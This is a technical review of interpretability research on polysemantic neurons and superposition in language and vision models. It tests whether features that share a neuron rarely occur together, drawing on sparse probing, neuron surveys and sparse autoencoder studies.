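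The order of events in training makes this explanation less certain. The model learned to predict the German phrases early and came to depend on the German neuron only later, without predicting them any better. At some point in training, 229 neurons had an F1 score of at least 0.85 for German, but removing most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss, so a neuron can evidently detect a feature well without the model depending on it.

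### Superposition or composition?

If one neuron predicts a feature poorly but several predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a composition of simpler features that each have their own neuron. "Athlete" could be a union of separate features for footballers, baseball players and other athletes. "Living female soccer player" could be a conjunction of "living", "female" and "plays soccer". In both cases, predicting the feature would take several neurons, though none is polysemantic.

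Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by checking which neurons are active together:

| Explanation | Active neurons when the feature is present | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Usually one | Other examples of the same kind |
| Conjunction | All | Other things with the same property |
| Superposition | All | Unrelated things |

All three neurons for "social security" fired for the phrase, so they don't form a union. But they would also all fire if each responded to a different property of the phrase, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the study doesn't rule out a conjunction of finer features. These neurons activate for a great variety of phrases, which makes a conjunction unlikely, but ruling it out relies solely on a human judgement that the phrases have nothing in common.

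Names for neurons can also be misleading. The neurons that distinguished types of athletes responded to words about their sports in general, except for the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canadian things.

A successful probe for a conjunction doesn't show that training created a representation of it. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result that a probe that combines enough neurons can read any conjunction of two features from a suitable random one-layer network. "Social security" is such a conjunction, with "social" at the previous token and "security" at the current one. The probe for it needed only three neurons, which is more impressive, but an experiment that removed or changed those neurons would be better evidence that the model uses this combination. Gurnee and colleagues ran such experiments on context neurons, but for compound words they relied on patterns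 in the weights.

### Large weights and negative constants

In the circle construction, more features require longer directions and a more negative constant. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its constant. In all seven models, this product was much more negative in the early layers, so they concluded that about the first quarter of the layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

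The evidence for this is indirect. The construction describes how to compress features into a few dimensions and recover them later, rather than how neurons compute new features. The paper also acknowledges that something else could produce the same pattern.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, later found the pattern in a different kind of neuron, one that responds to the same inputs in models trained from different random initializations. These neurons tended to have larger weights and more strongly negative biases than others in the same layer, and most seemed to have a single clear meaning. The monosemantic neurons in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues also had negative biases.

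A negative constant keeps a neuron inactive unless its input closely matches the weights. This is equally useful whether the neuron detects one rare feature or many rare features that never occur together. The pattern may therefore indicate that a neuron seldom fires, however many features it responds to. The 2023 result compares layers and the 2024 result compares neurons within a layer, so they can both be correct, but the pattern alone is not enough to identify superposition.

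### More neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer neurons, on average, to represent a feature. This is what one might expect if neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them, since larger models would then share neurons between features less. But representing compound words took about as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest has 43 times as many neurons.

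They attribute this to larger models also learning more features. A small model may have learned the common phrases already, while a large one uses its additional neurons for rarer facts. The large model may also split a feature into finer ones, for example by separating capital letters in abbreviations from capital letters in shouting. The number of features then grows along with the number of neurons, so the result neither contradicts nor confirms the capacity account.

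*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) instead counted how many n-grams reliably activate each neuron. This number was lower in larger models, which also had more neurons that respond to only a few n-grams. This result is closer to the capacity account's prediction. The two results are compatible, because the number of neurons needed to recognize a phrase can stay the same while each neuron responds to fewer phrases.

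### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) found that labels that exclude each other share many units in GPT-2. The study compared the 30% of units with the highest activations for positive film reviews with the 30% with the highest for negative ones. More than 60% of the units in each set were also in the other, compared with the 30% expected by chance. However, some units may have high activations for all text. The units are also components of the model's hidden state rather than neurons with their own nonlinear function. As with n-grams, the labels never co-occur by design, because each review is either positive or negative.

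They also found that different labels often produced different ranges of activation in the same unit. This limits single-neuron probes, which have only one threshold and so cannot pick out a feature whose activations lie between those of two others.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features that neurons mix together. If they succeed, probes that use their latents should predict features better than ordinary probes do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on over 100 datasets and found no improvement over established methods. This doesn't count strongly against superposition, because the autoencoders may have failed to find the right features. An improvement would not have proved superposition either, because Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

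Other work has strengthened the case that individual neurons are meaningful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Keeping the activations of about 200 neurons and replacing all the others with averages preserved the model's behaviour almost completely. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many latents to do the same. The result extends the 2023 finding about neuron axes to a newer model and adds an intervention. It doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron's other meanings may never come up in short sentences that test verb agreement.

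*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines a confusion that can affect measures of polysemanticity. A neuron may seem to have several meanings when it actually responds to one word form in all its senses.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced polysemantic neurons under controlled conditions in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at any token. To measure how understandable the neurons were, they had another language model describe each one and then use the description to predict when it would fire. These predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Accuracy was only 67% for an ordinary model with just as many neurons, so in this case adding neurons alone did not make individual neurons much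 easier to understand.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because the sparse neurons are mostly monosemantic, this is good evidence that compressing a layer can make neurons polysemantic in a model trained on natural language.

In this model, one can also calculate how often neurons in a random group would fire together. If 150 of the 8,192 sparse neurons are chosen at random, at least one is active at about 14% of tokens, but two or more are active together at fewer than 1%. Even a random group would therefore easily satisfy the weak version of the prediction. Researchers can observe exactly when each sparse neuron fires, so they could check whether neurons in the groups that training produced fire together even less often.

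## Surveys of neurons in vision and language models

In a survey, researchers look for whatever activates a given neuron, rather than choosing a feature and looking for neurons that detect it, as they do with a sparse probe. Surveys can therefore reveal combinations of features that nobody would have thought to test. According to Black and colleagues, researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and noticing that they fall into several distinct groups. If the prediction is right, the features that define these groups should rarely occur together.

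### Cats and cars

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The front of a car seldom appears in the same photograph as a cat's face or legs, so those two pairs seem to fit the prediction. The third pair contradicts it, because many photographs of cats show both the face and the legs.

Treating "cat" as a single feature would remove the contradiction. However, the face and the legs would be combined because they belong to the same animal, which is also why they occur together.

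The pairing of cats with cars is weak evidence too. Suppose cats appear in 1% of photographs and car fronts in 2%. If the two were independent, 200 photographs in a million would contain both, and only a count well below 200 would show that they occur together less often than chance. ImageNet's labels cannot provide this count because each photograph has only one label, so no two labels ever occur together. An estimate would need a list of all the objects in each photograph and their positions.

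Synthesized images give better evidence that the neuron really has several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that everything in such an image is there because it increased the neuron's activation, so these images show what causes a neuron to fire. Real photographs can then show whether anything else activates it.

They regard polysemantic neurons as one kind of "multifaceted" neuron, which responds to several different cases. The neuron that detects dogs' heads from any angle is also multifaceted. InceptionV1 first detects heads facing left and heads facing right with separate neurons that inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to both. A head cannot face both ways at once, so this later neuron combines two mutually exclusive features. It would not normally be called polysemantic, because both features are dogs' heads. Combining mutually exclusive cases can evidently be useful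 even without a shortage of neurons.

### From a car detector to dog detectors

InceptionV1 has a pure car detector in layer mixed4c that responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and car windows in the upper part. Its signal spreads over dog detectors in the next layer.

Olah and colleagues considered the mixing deliberate because the network had already separated cars from dogs. If the network had detected both by the same process, polysemantic neurons might have been hard to avoid.

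This argument rules out one kind of accident, but not the kind that Lecomte and colleagues describe. Random initial weights could have connected the car detector to some dog detectors, and training could have kept these connections because they did little harm. Still, the car signal in the dog detectors probably has a function. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a whole layer, so any information about cars must pass through the next layer to reach the output. If that layer has no pure car detector, other neurons have to carry the information.

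It is less clear why the car feature is combined with dogs in particular. ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dogs, so a network trained on it needs many dog detectors. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), "dog" is the most common label for the neurons of a ResNet50 image classifier, covering over 146 of 2,048 neurons (about 7%). If InceptionV1 had the same proportion of dog detectors and spread the car feature across ten randomly chosen neurons, there would be a 52% chance that at least one was a dog detector, but the chance that most of them were would be far below 1%.

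Chance could therefore explain why an occasional dog detector also responds to cars, but not why the neurons that carry a car feature are mostly dog detectors. Cars and dogs may share neurons because they rarely appear in the same photograph, or because a network with many dog detectors can tolerate errors in a few of them. Comparing dogs with animals that are just as rare in pictures of cars, but that fewer neurons detect, would help distinguish these explanations.

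### Why later layers might be more polysemantic

In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers detect higher-level features, which are rarer. A floppy ear, for example, appears in far fewer places than an edge. Their toy models also had more polysemantic neurons when features were sparser.

*SemanticLens* supports part of this explanation. In ResNet50, low-level concepts such as textures are more common in earlier layers, and higher-level concepts are more common in later ones. But this doesn't show how often each concept occurs in photographs.

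Depth itself is probably not the cause, because Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer may distinguish interpretations of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. These features would also be very sparse, so sparsity could explain both observations.

But both observations were already known when Elhage and colleagues proposed the explanation, and other properties of an image classifier also change with depth. Neurons in later layers receive input from a larger part of the photograph, which is more likely to contain two objects at once, and this should make it more harmful for features to share a neuron. People may also find it easier to recognize what a group of edges has in common than what a group of objects does. A better test would measure how rare the features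 in each layer are and compare layers at similar depths.

### Lipstick and wild boars

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, measured how clearly the images that activate a neuron fall into groups. They studied the next-to-last layer of several ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 neurons. The method had four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly.
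2. Crop each image to the part responsible for the activation.
3. Convert the crops into points with CLIP, a model that places similar images close together.
4. Divide the points into two clusters, and subtract the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them.

A large result means that the neuron responds to two visually distinct kinds of image. Most neurons in ResNet-50 had a small result, but a few hundred had a larger one. Examples of polysemantic neurons include:

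| Neuron | One group of images | Another group of images |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Lipstick | Wild boars |
| 1381 | Printed letters | Orcas |
| 915 | Badgers | Ketchup and mustard on hot dogs |
| 916 | Two dogs | Bird wings |

Lipstick and wild boars presumably rarely appear together. This is less clear for printed letters, because signs, packaging and watermarks appear in all kinds of photographs. Dreyer and colleagues did not measure how often any of these pairs co-occur.

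Their method is also more likely to identify a neuron as polysemantic if its features rarely occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to both boats and water. Many of the images that activate it most strongly would contain both, so the crops would look similar, the clusters would be close together, and the neuron would appear monosemantic. A neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars has no such overlap and gets a high score. If the features of high-scoring neurons rarely occur together, that would therefore be partly a product of the method.

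Dreyer and colleagues also examined whether a neuron detects its two groups of images in different ways. For each image, they estimated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's activation, by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in it. They then clustered the images by these contributions. If lipstick and wild boars activate a neuron through different earlier neurons, the neuron is less likely to be detecting a subtle property they share.

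Neuron 271 responds to toy windmills and dogs, which CLIP places in separate clusters, so it looks polysemantic. But the contributions from the previous layer are similar for both, and the neuron seems to detect triangular shapes found in windmills and dogs' ears. Comparing contributions can also make one feature look like two, since the detector of dogs' heads gets its input through different neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads.

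The number of polysemantic neurons is also uncertain. Dreyer and colleagues show five randomly chosen neurons and describe three as polysemantic. If only 300 of the 2,048 neurons were polysemantic, the chance of finding at least three among five would be about 3%. People may therefore classify more neurons as polysemantic than the clustering method does.

Neurons in ResNet-34 appeared somewhat less polysemantic than those in ResNet-101. The capacity account might lead us to expect the opposite, because ResNet-34 has only 512 neurons in the corresponding layer. But ResNet-34 may also have learned fewer features, and Dreyer and colleagues left a proper comparison to future work.

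### Automated explanations of GPT-2

The largest of these surveys, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), covers all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from examples of text and the neuron's activations. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

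Over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is polysemantic. OpenAI's summary of the work notes that the neuron may instead represent a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did, so some neurons may have scored low because GPT-4 explained them badly.

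A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. Bricken and colleagues point out that Bills and colleagues scored explanations on a mixture of random text and the text that activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron is inactive on most random text, a good score mainly requires telling its strong activations from zero, so an explanation could omit a feature that activates the neuron weakly and still score well.

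*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons with the best explanations and found that even these explanations had a precision of 0.64, meaning that about a third of the activations they predicted did not occur.

The survey therefore gives no reliable count of polysemantic neurons. It also doesn't test the prediction about co-occurrence, because even a perfect explanation of a neuron, such as "legal terms or names of birds", wouldn't show how often legal terms and bird names occur together.

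### Do the contexts exclude each other?

Bricken and colleagues describe several neurons in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The contexts they list for three of these neurons differ in whether they can apply to the same token:

| Neuron | Contexts | Can they overlap at a token? |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron described earlier | Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests, Korean text | Rarely |
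| 489 | Various languages other than English | Rarely |
| 470 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs | Often |

Base64 encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A web address inside an HTML label may contain a base64 string, so one token can belong to several of neuron 470's contexts.

Bricken and colleagues comment that neuron 489 makes sense as a superposition strategy because languages are essentially mutually exclusive. But Korean and computer code are just as mutually exclusive as Korean and Russian, so exclusivity alone doesn't explain why the neuron specializes in languages. The neuron may instead detect one broad feature, text that isn't in English.

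Neuron 470 may similarly detect text written for computers. If we accept such broad features, neither neuron clearly combines unrelated features. If we don't, neuron 489 fits the prediction and neuron 470 contradicts it. Accepting a broad feature only for neuron 470 would remove the contradiction but keep the favourable example.

The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean fits the hypothesis better, because no obvious description covers all four. An article may contain both citations and dialogue, but hardly ever at the same token. But almost any four contexts, such as recipes, DNA sequences, Arabic text and football results, would rarely share a token, so this neuron is consistent with the weak version of the prediction but doesn't test the comparative one.

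The GPT2-Medium neuron for list commas, certain adjectives and some prepositions combines features that can't occur on the same token, where they would interfere, but often occur in the same sentence. This fits the idea that features can share a neuron with little interference if they never coincide. It doesn't fit the suggestion that networks combine features from different contexts so that later layers can tell them apart, because these features occur in the same kinds of text.

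These examples are also not a random sample. Bricken and colleagues came across neurons 489 and 470 while looking for the neurons most similar to learned features for Arabic script and base64. One of them also scored a mixed sample of neurons and learned features without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not guess what it represented. Neurons with a clear list of contexts are therefore unusual, and we don't know whether the features of neurons that are harder to interpret co-occur more often.

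### One word with several senses

Some neurons respond to several meanings because those meanings share a word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa studied how much this contributes to apparent polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may seem to combine two unrelated concepts when it actually detects the word.

They used SemCor, a collection of 37,176 sentences in which people have marked the senses of words. From it they chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses. They then compared pairs of sentences in a 2×2 design, which can be illustrated with "bank":

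| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "Bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different words | "Bank" (money) and a synonym | "Bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

For each pair, they recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the last token of each word and measured how similar the two sets of activations were. They did this in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

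Activations were most similar for the same word with the same meaning and least similar for different words with different meanings. More importantly, in all nine models, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarize this with the ratio

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different).

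If sharing a word adds F to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, this becomes

R = (F − M) / (F + M).

The word's share of the total effect, F/(F + M), is therefore (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. The word's share is largest in the early layers, where Elhage and colleagues noticed extremely polysemantic neurons. Some of those neurons may respond to a word such as "die" in all its senses.

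Ait Hou and Hwa also applied standard measures of polysemanticity to their data. Among pairs of inputs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. They caution that this figure, the confound ratio, applies only to words with several meanings and isn't an estimate of how much polysemanticity is exaggerated overall.

The ratio also depends on which pairs one compares. In the 2×2 design, about 81,400 of the 134,600 sentence pairs (60%) share a word. If the 57% came from these pairs, it would be roughly what we would expect even if neurons ignored word forms. It would be striking if it came from all possible sentence pairs, because very few of those share one of the chosen words.

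Ait Hou and Hwa made a more cautious estimate by identifying form detectors, which are neurons that consistently respond more to a particular word than to other words. In GPT-2, 67% of form detectors distinguished poorly between the word's two senses, and only 0.1% distinguished strongly. After correcting for form detectors, they reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons they had flagged as polysemantic, which left about nine out of ten unexplained. They consider the reclassified share a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 best form detectors for each word.

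They also tested what neurons do by replacing their activations with averages. In GPT-2, removing neurons that responded selectively to one group of senses increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.62 on sentences with those senses and by 0.10 on sentences with the other senses. For the other group, the increase on matching sentences was 0.55. Removing neurons that did not distinguish the senses changed perplexity by less than 0.2. These results suggest that the two kinds of neuron have different roles, but removing random neurons changed perplexity by up to 0.64, and only the 2.62 increase exceeds that.

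Form detectors matter for the prediction because a word normally has only one sense at a time. The financial and river senses of "bank", for example, almost never occur at the same token. If a survey treated them as separate features, their lift would be very low, and the neuron would count as support for the prediction even if it only detected the word.

A neuron that detects a word's form can still be polysemantic. If each of 407 words has 50 form detectors in a layer of 3,072 neurons, the average neuron is a form detector for 6.6 words. Some of the 50 may respond only slightly more to their word than to others, but many neurons must still be on the lists for several words. To explain why particular features share a neuron, we would then have to explain why particular words do. As with the compound words studied in sparse probing, different words never occur at the same token, so we can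 learn little from their low lift.

### What surveys miss

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can hide a feature completely. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues' small model. In the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found Arabic for only one neuron, in a single example. Yet the direction they later found for Arabic script had substantial weights on 27 neurons. The three largest weights were negative, so Arabic text would tend to lower those neurons' activations, which a list of strong activations cannot show.

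The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may also show only one of its concepts. Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's different concepts often occupy different ranges of activation. To avoid this problem, Bricken and colleagues divided the range of activation into 11 equal intervals and examined examples from each.

Another difficulty is deciding which features are unrelated. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron for donuts and carrots as polysemantic, but describes one for airplanes and airports, which both belong to aviation, as monosemantic. Airplanes and airports often appear together, so treating them as one feature removes a pair that would have counted against the prediction.

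People can also describe the same neuron differently. Dreyer and colleagues describe ResNet-50's neuron 1506 as responding to white spots on dark round objects or on birds' wings, and consider these features fairly closely related. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe the same neuron as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, which makes it sound much more polysemantic. In a test for *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), one participant rejected even the simple label "curvy" for a group of images and proposed "sinusoidal".

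Automated labelling requires a similar judgement about whether two labels describe different features. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives a neuron several labels and uses a fixed threshold to drop labels that are too similar. It labels one neuron with both polka dots and metal textures, and notes that the textures are mostly black and white. The neuron may therefore combine two features or detect a single black-and-white pattern.

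This problem remains even when we know exactly what is in an image. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) used artificial images of simple shapes to study CLIP. One neuron responded to squares and circles but only weakly to triangles, which the paper presents as strong evidence of superposition. But "square" and "circle" are the experimenters' labels, and the neuron might detect a single property that both shapes share, such as being equally wide at the top and bottom. Even if it responds to two separate features, that alone doesn't establish superposition.

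People can find patterns in examples even when the direction they are examining isn't special. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2021 that found coherent patterns among the strongest examples for random directions about as often as for neurons. A survey could use random directions as a control by having annotators list features for neurons and random directions without knowing which is which. If the features listed for random directions co-occurred as rarely as those listed for neurons, the low co-occurrence would result from how people interpret examples and would not be evidence about how networks use neurons.

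## Measuring co-occurrence among features that share a neuron

None of these surveys counted how often the features on a neuron occur together. Such a count would test the comparative version of the prediction directly, provided that researchers also made it for features that don't share a neuron. The test has five steps:

1. Collect features without looking at the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly. Human labels or the latents of a sparse autoencoder could serve.
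2. For every neuron in a layer, list the features that strongly drive it.
3. Record which features are active on each input, and compute the lift of every pair that shares a neuron.
4. Find pairs in the same layer that don't share a neuron but have similar frequencies and topics.
5. Compare the lift of the two groups.

The second step needs a definition of "strongly". A correlation cutoff of 0.5 would exclude the most polysemantic neurons, because if ten independent features contribute equally to a neuron, each correlates with it at only 1/√10, or about 0.32. Low correlations are common in practice. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found that for 82% of the latents it examined in Claude 3 Sonnet, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3.

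Correlation can also pair features that don't share a neuron. Suppose a neuron detects only cars, and most pictures of cars show a road. Roads then correlate with the neuron's activation, so "car" and "road" appear to share the neuron, and their lift is high. Researchers can avoid this by using inputs that contain only one of the two features, or by adding a feature to the network's activations and checking whether the neuron responds.

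*Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models* (2022) gives a real example of the problem. Determiners and nouns shared about 54% of their top neurons, while some other pairs of grammatical properties shared none. The study attributes the overlap to the fact that Arabic determiners often join with nouns to form single words. Because one word can contain both, we can't tell from the overlap whether the neurons would respond to each separately.

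Counting when latents are active can also be a problem, because some autoencoders keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. Whether a latent fires at one token then depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead gives each latent a fixed threshold, calibrated on five million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as before.

For rare features, researchers can add up the joint occurrences of all pairs that share a neuron and divide by the total expected by chance. Error bars that treat the pairs as independent would be too narrow, because the same feature belongs to many pairs. It is better to shuffle features of similar frequency among the neurons many times and count how often the shuffled data give a ratio at least as low.

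### When rare co-occurrence shows nothing

Suppose a survey of ten million tokens finds 100 pairs of apparently unrelated features that share a neuron. Each feature is active at 10,000 tokens. On average, the two features in a pair are active together at four tokens. Independent features would be active together at ten, so the lift is 0.4. The network seems to use separate neurons for features that occur together.

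But suppose that half of the text is code and half is prose, and that each feature occurs in only one of them. Features within the same half are independent of each other. Two code features then coincide at 20 tokens, and a code feature never coincides with a prose feature. The low average could simply mean that 80 of the 100 pairs combine code with prose:

| Pairs | Code with prose | Same kind of text | Average joint tokens | Lift |
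|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a neuron | 80 | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Random, not sharing | 50 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Matched for topic, not sharing | 80 | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |

The pairs that share a neuron differ from random pairs but not from matched ones.

The interpretation depends on why so many pairs combine code with prose. If the survey kept only pairs that looked unrelated, that selection created the excess. If it included every pair that shares a neuron, the excess suggests that the network combines features from different kinds of text, as Lecomte and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues thought it might. In that case, matching for topic would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. It would be best to include every pair and report the comparison both with and without matching for topic.

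### The nearest measurements

A short literature search found no study that ran this test in a trained language model. The search did not specifically target studies of vision models.

Some studies count shared neurons but not co-occurrence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) selected the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each of several concepts. Different parts of speech shared about 38% of these neurons in a language model, and about 18% of the corresponding latents in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. A word normally has only one part of speech at a time, so these labels rarely occur together, whether or not they share neurons.

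Other studies compare co-occurrence with the overlap between feature directions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use two sets of 100 features, and each input contains two random features from one of the sets. If both sets are equally common, two features from the same set have a lift of about 1.01, and two from different sets have a lift of 0. Inner products between features from different sets varied more than those between features from the same set, and some were strongly negative. The network thus distinguished features that never occur together from features that occur together about as often as chance predicts, even though the expected benefit of doing so is small. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe these results as very preliminary. The model's compressed layer also has no neurons.

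Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes similar overlap in a one-layer transformer trained on text, which passes information about 4,096 tokens through 256 dimensions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the probability that "utions" comes next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. If training could set each of these weights separately, nothing in the data would make this one large. The weight has little effect because other parts of the model counteract it. Many weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku also connect features that are never active together in millions of tokens.

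These examples support only the weak version. They show that a network can tolerate overlap between things that don't occur together, but not that such overlap is more common than overlap between things that do.

The prediction also assumes that overlap does harm when both features are present. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found some evidence for this in small models trained to follow artificial commands, and in large language models answering multi-step questions and recalling facts in several languages. The models made more errors when they had to combine concepts with similar directions. However, a model might represent two concepts with similar directions because it never learned to distinguish them well, and that failure would itself cause errors.

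### Do latents that fire together have similar directions?

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents by co-occurrence and, separately, by direction.

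The two groupings agreed more closely than they did after random shuffling, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These numbers rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is. Latents that fire in the same passages evidently tend to have similar directions, which seems to be the opposite of the prediction.

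But the analysis could hardly have detected the predicted effect. Of the co-occurrence measures that Li and colleagues tried, the phi coefficient gave the best match with direction. For two latents that both fire at rate p and have lift L, it equals

φ = p(L − 1)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.01, φ is 1 if the latents always fire together, 0 if they are independent, and −0.01 if they never fire together. Latents that never fire together therefore have almost the same φ as independent ones, so the groups mainly reflect which latents fire together more often than chance.

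The directions also depend on the autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several kinds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents. They measured the interference between latents i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between their directions, π is how often they fire together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they do.

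An autoencoder has an encoder, which detects the latents in an activation, and a decoder, which adds up their directions to reconstruct the activation. In the most restricted version, the encoder and decoder used the same directions, all of length 1, and there was no bias. Latents that often fired strongly together in this version were nearly perpendicular or pointed slightly away from each other. When the encoder could have its own directions, many such latents pointed in similar directions.

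The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the autoencoder. When the encoder and decoder share directions, a latent picks up part of the signal from any active latent that overlaps with it, and training reduces this error by pushing their directions apart. A separate encoder can learn not to respond to the other latent, so the decoder directions can stay close. Since most practical autoencoders have a separate encoder, the pattern that Li and colleagues found may partly reflect the autoencoder they used.

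Measured co-occurrence also depends on the autoencoder's size. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found clusters of latents in GPT-2 Small that fired together. These clusters became smaller and rarer as the autoencoder became wider. One appeared to track the position within a web address. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) warns that such latents may fire together because they represent neighbouring values of one property, rather than separate concepts that often occur together. Lift doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

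### Why autoencoders merge features that occur together

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that latents become polysemantic because features occur together. It models an activation as the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The directions are perpendicular, each concept is either present or absent, and concepts may occur together in any pattern. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation accurately (low distortion) with few active latents (low rate). A latent's polysemanticity is 1 minus its largest squared cosine with any concept's direction, so a latent that mixes two concepts equally scores ½.

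If every latent represents a single concept, each active latent removes one unit of squared error, so the average error plus the average number of active latents equals the average number of concepts present. A latent that represents two concepts can remove two units of error at once. The study's main result is that if the best autoencoder with a given number of active latents is polysemantic, a monosemantic one must activate more latents to match its accuracy.

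The simplest example has three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents. One option is to represent B and C and ignore A, which causes an error whenever A is present. Another is to have one latent for C and one that fires only when A and B occur together. This causes an error whenever exactly one of A and B is present, so it is better if

P(A and B) > P(B without A),

which means that A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. This is the reverse of the condition for storing two features as x₁ − x₂, which was better than dropping one if they occurred together in fewer than half of those inputs.

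Whether merging helps again depends on co-occurrence, not correlation. If A and B are independent and each occurs in 60% of inputs, merging them is better than ignoring A, although their lift is only 1. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, and 40% of the inputs containing one also contain the other, their lift is 40, but merging them is not better than ignoring A.

The experiments are better evidence for the tradeoff than for co-occurrence as its cause. The main experiment used 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions. Forcing the latents to be monosemantic increased the error or the number of active latents. The sweep varied the number of latents allowed to be active and the penalty on polysemanticity, but not how often the concepts occurred together. Twenty directions also cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so some of the mixing may have come from overlap between the concepts' directions.

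In real language models the true concepts are unknown, so the study instead checked whether nine existing measures of autoencoder quality behaved as a measure of polysemanticity should under the theory, and none clearly did. One measure, which uses a language model to judge explanations, ordered one set of Gemma autoencoders incorrectly in 89% of comparisons. These results are a reason to distrust the measures, but they aren't evidence that co-occurrence makes latents polysemantic in language models.

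*A is for Absorption* (2024) isolates the effect of co-occurrence more clearly. It used four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents, enough for each feature to have its own. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latents became mixed. The same can happen with the features "starts with S" and "short". The latent for "short" absorbs the direction of "starts with S", whose own latent stays inactive when the word is "short". This reduces the number of active latents from two to one without losing information.

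### Sharing a latent and sharing a neuron

Latents combine features that occur together, while neurons should combine features that rarely do, because the two kinds of combination cause errors in different situations. A merged latent represents both features at once, so it causes errors when only one is present. Features that share a neuron can remain separate because other neurons help tell them apart, and errors arise mainly when both features are present.

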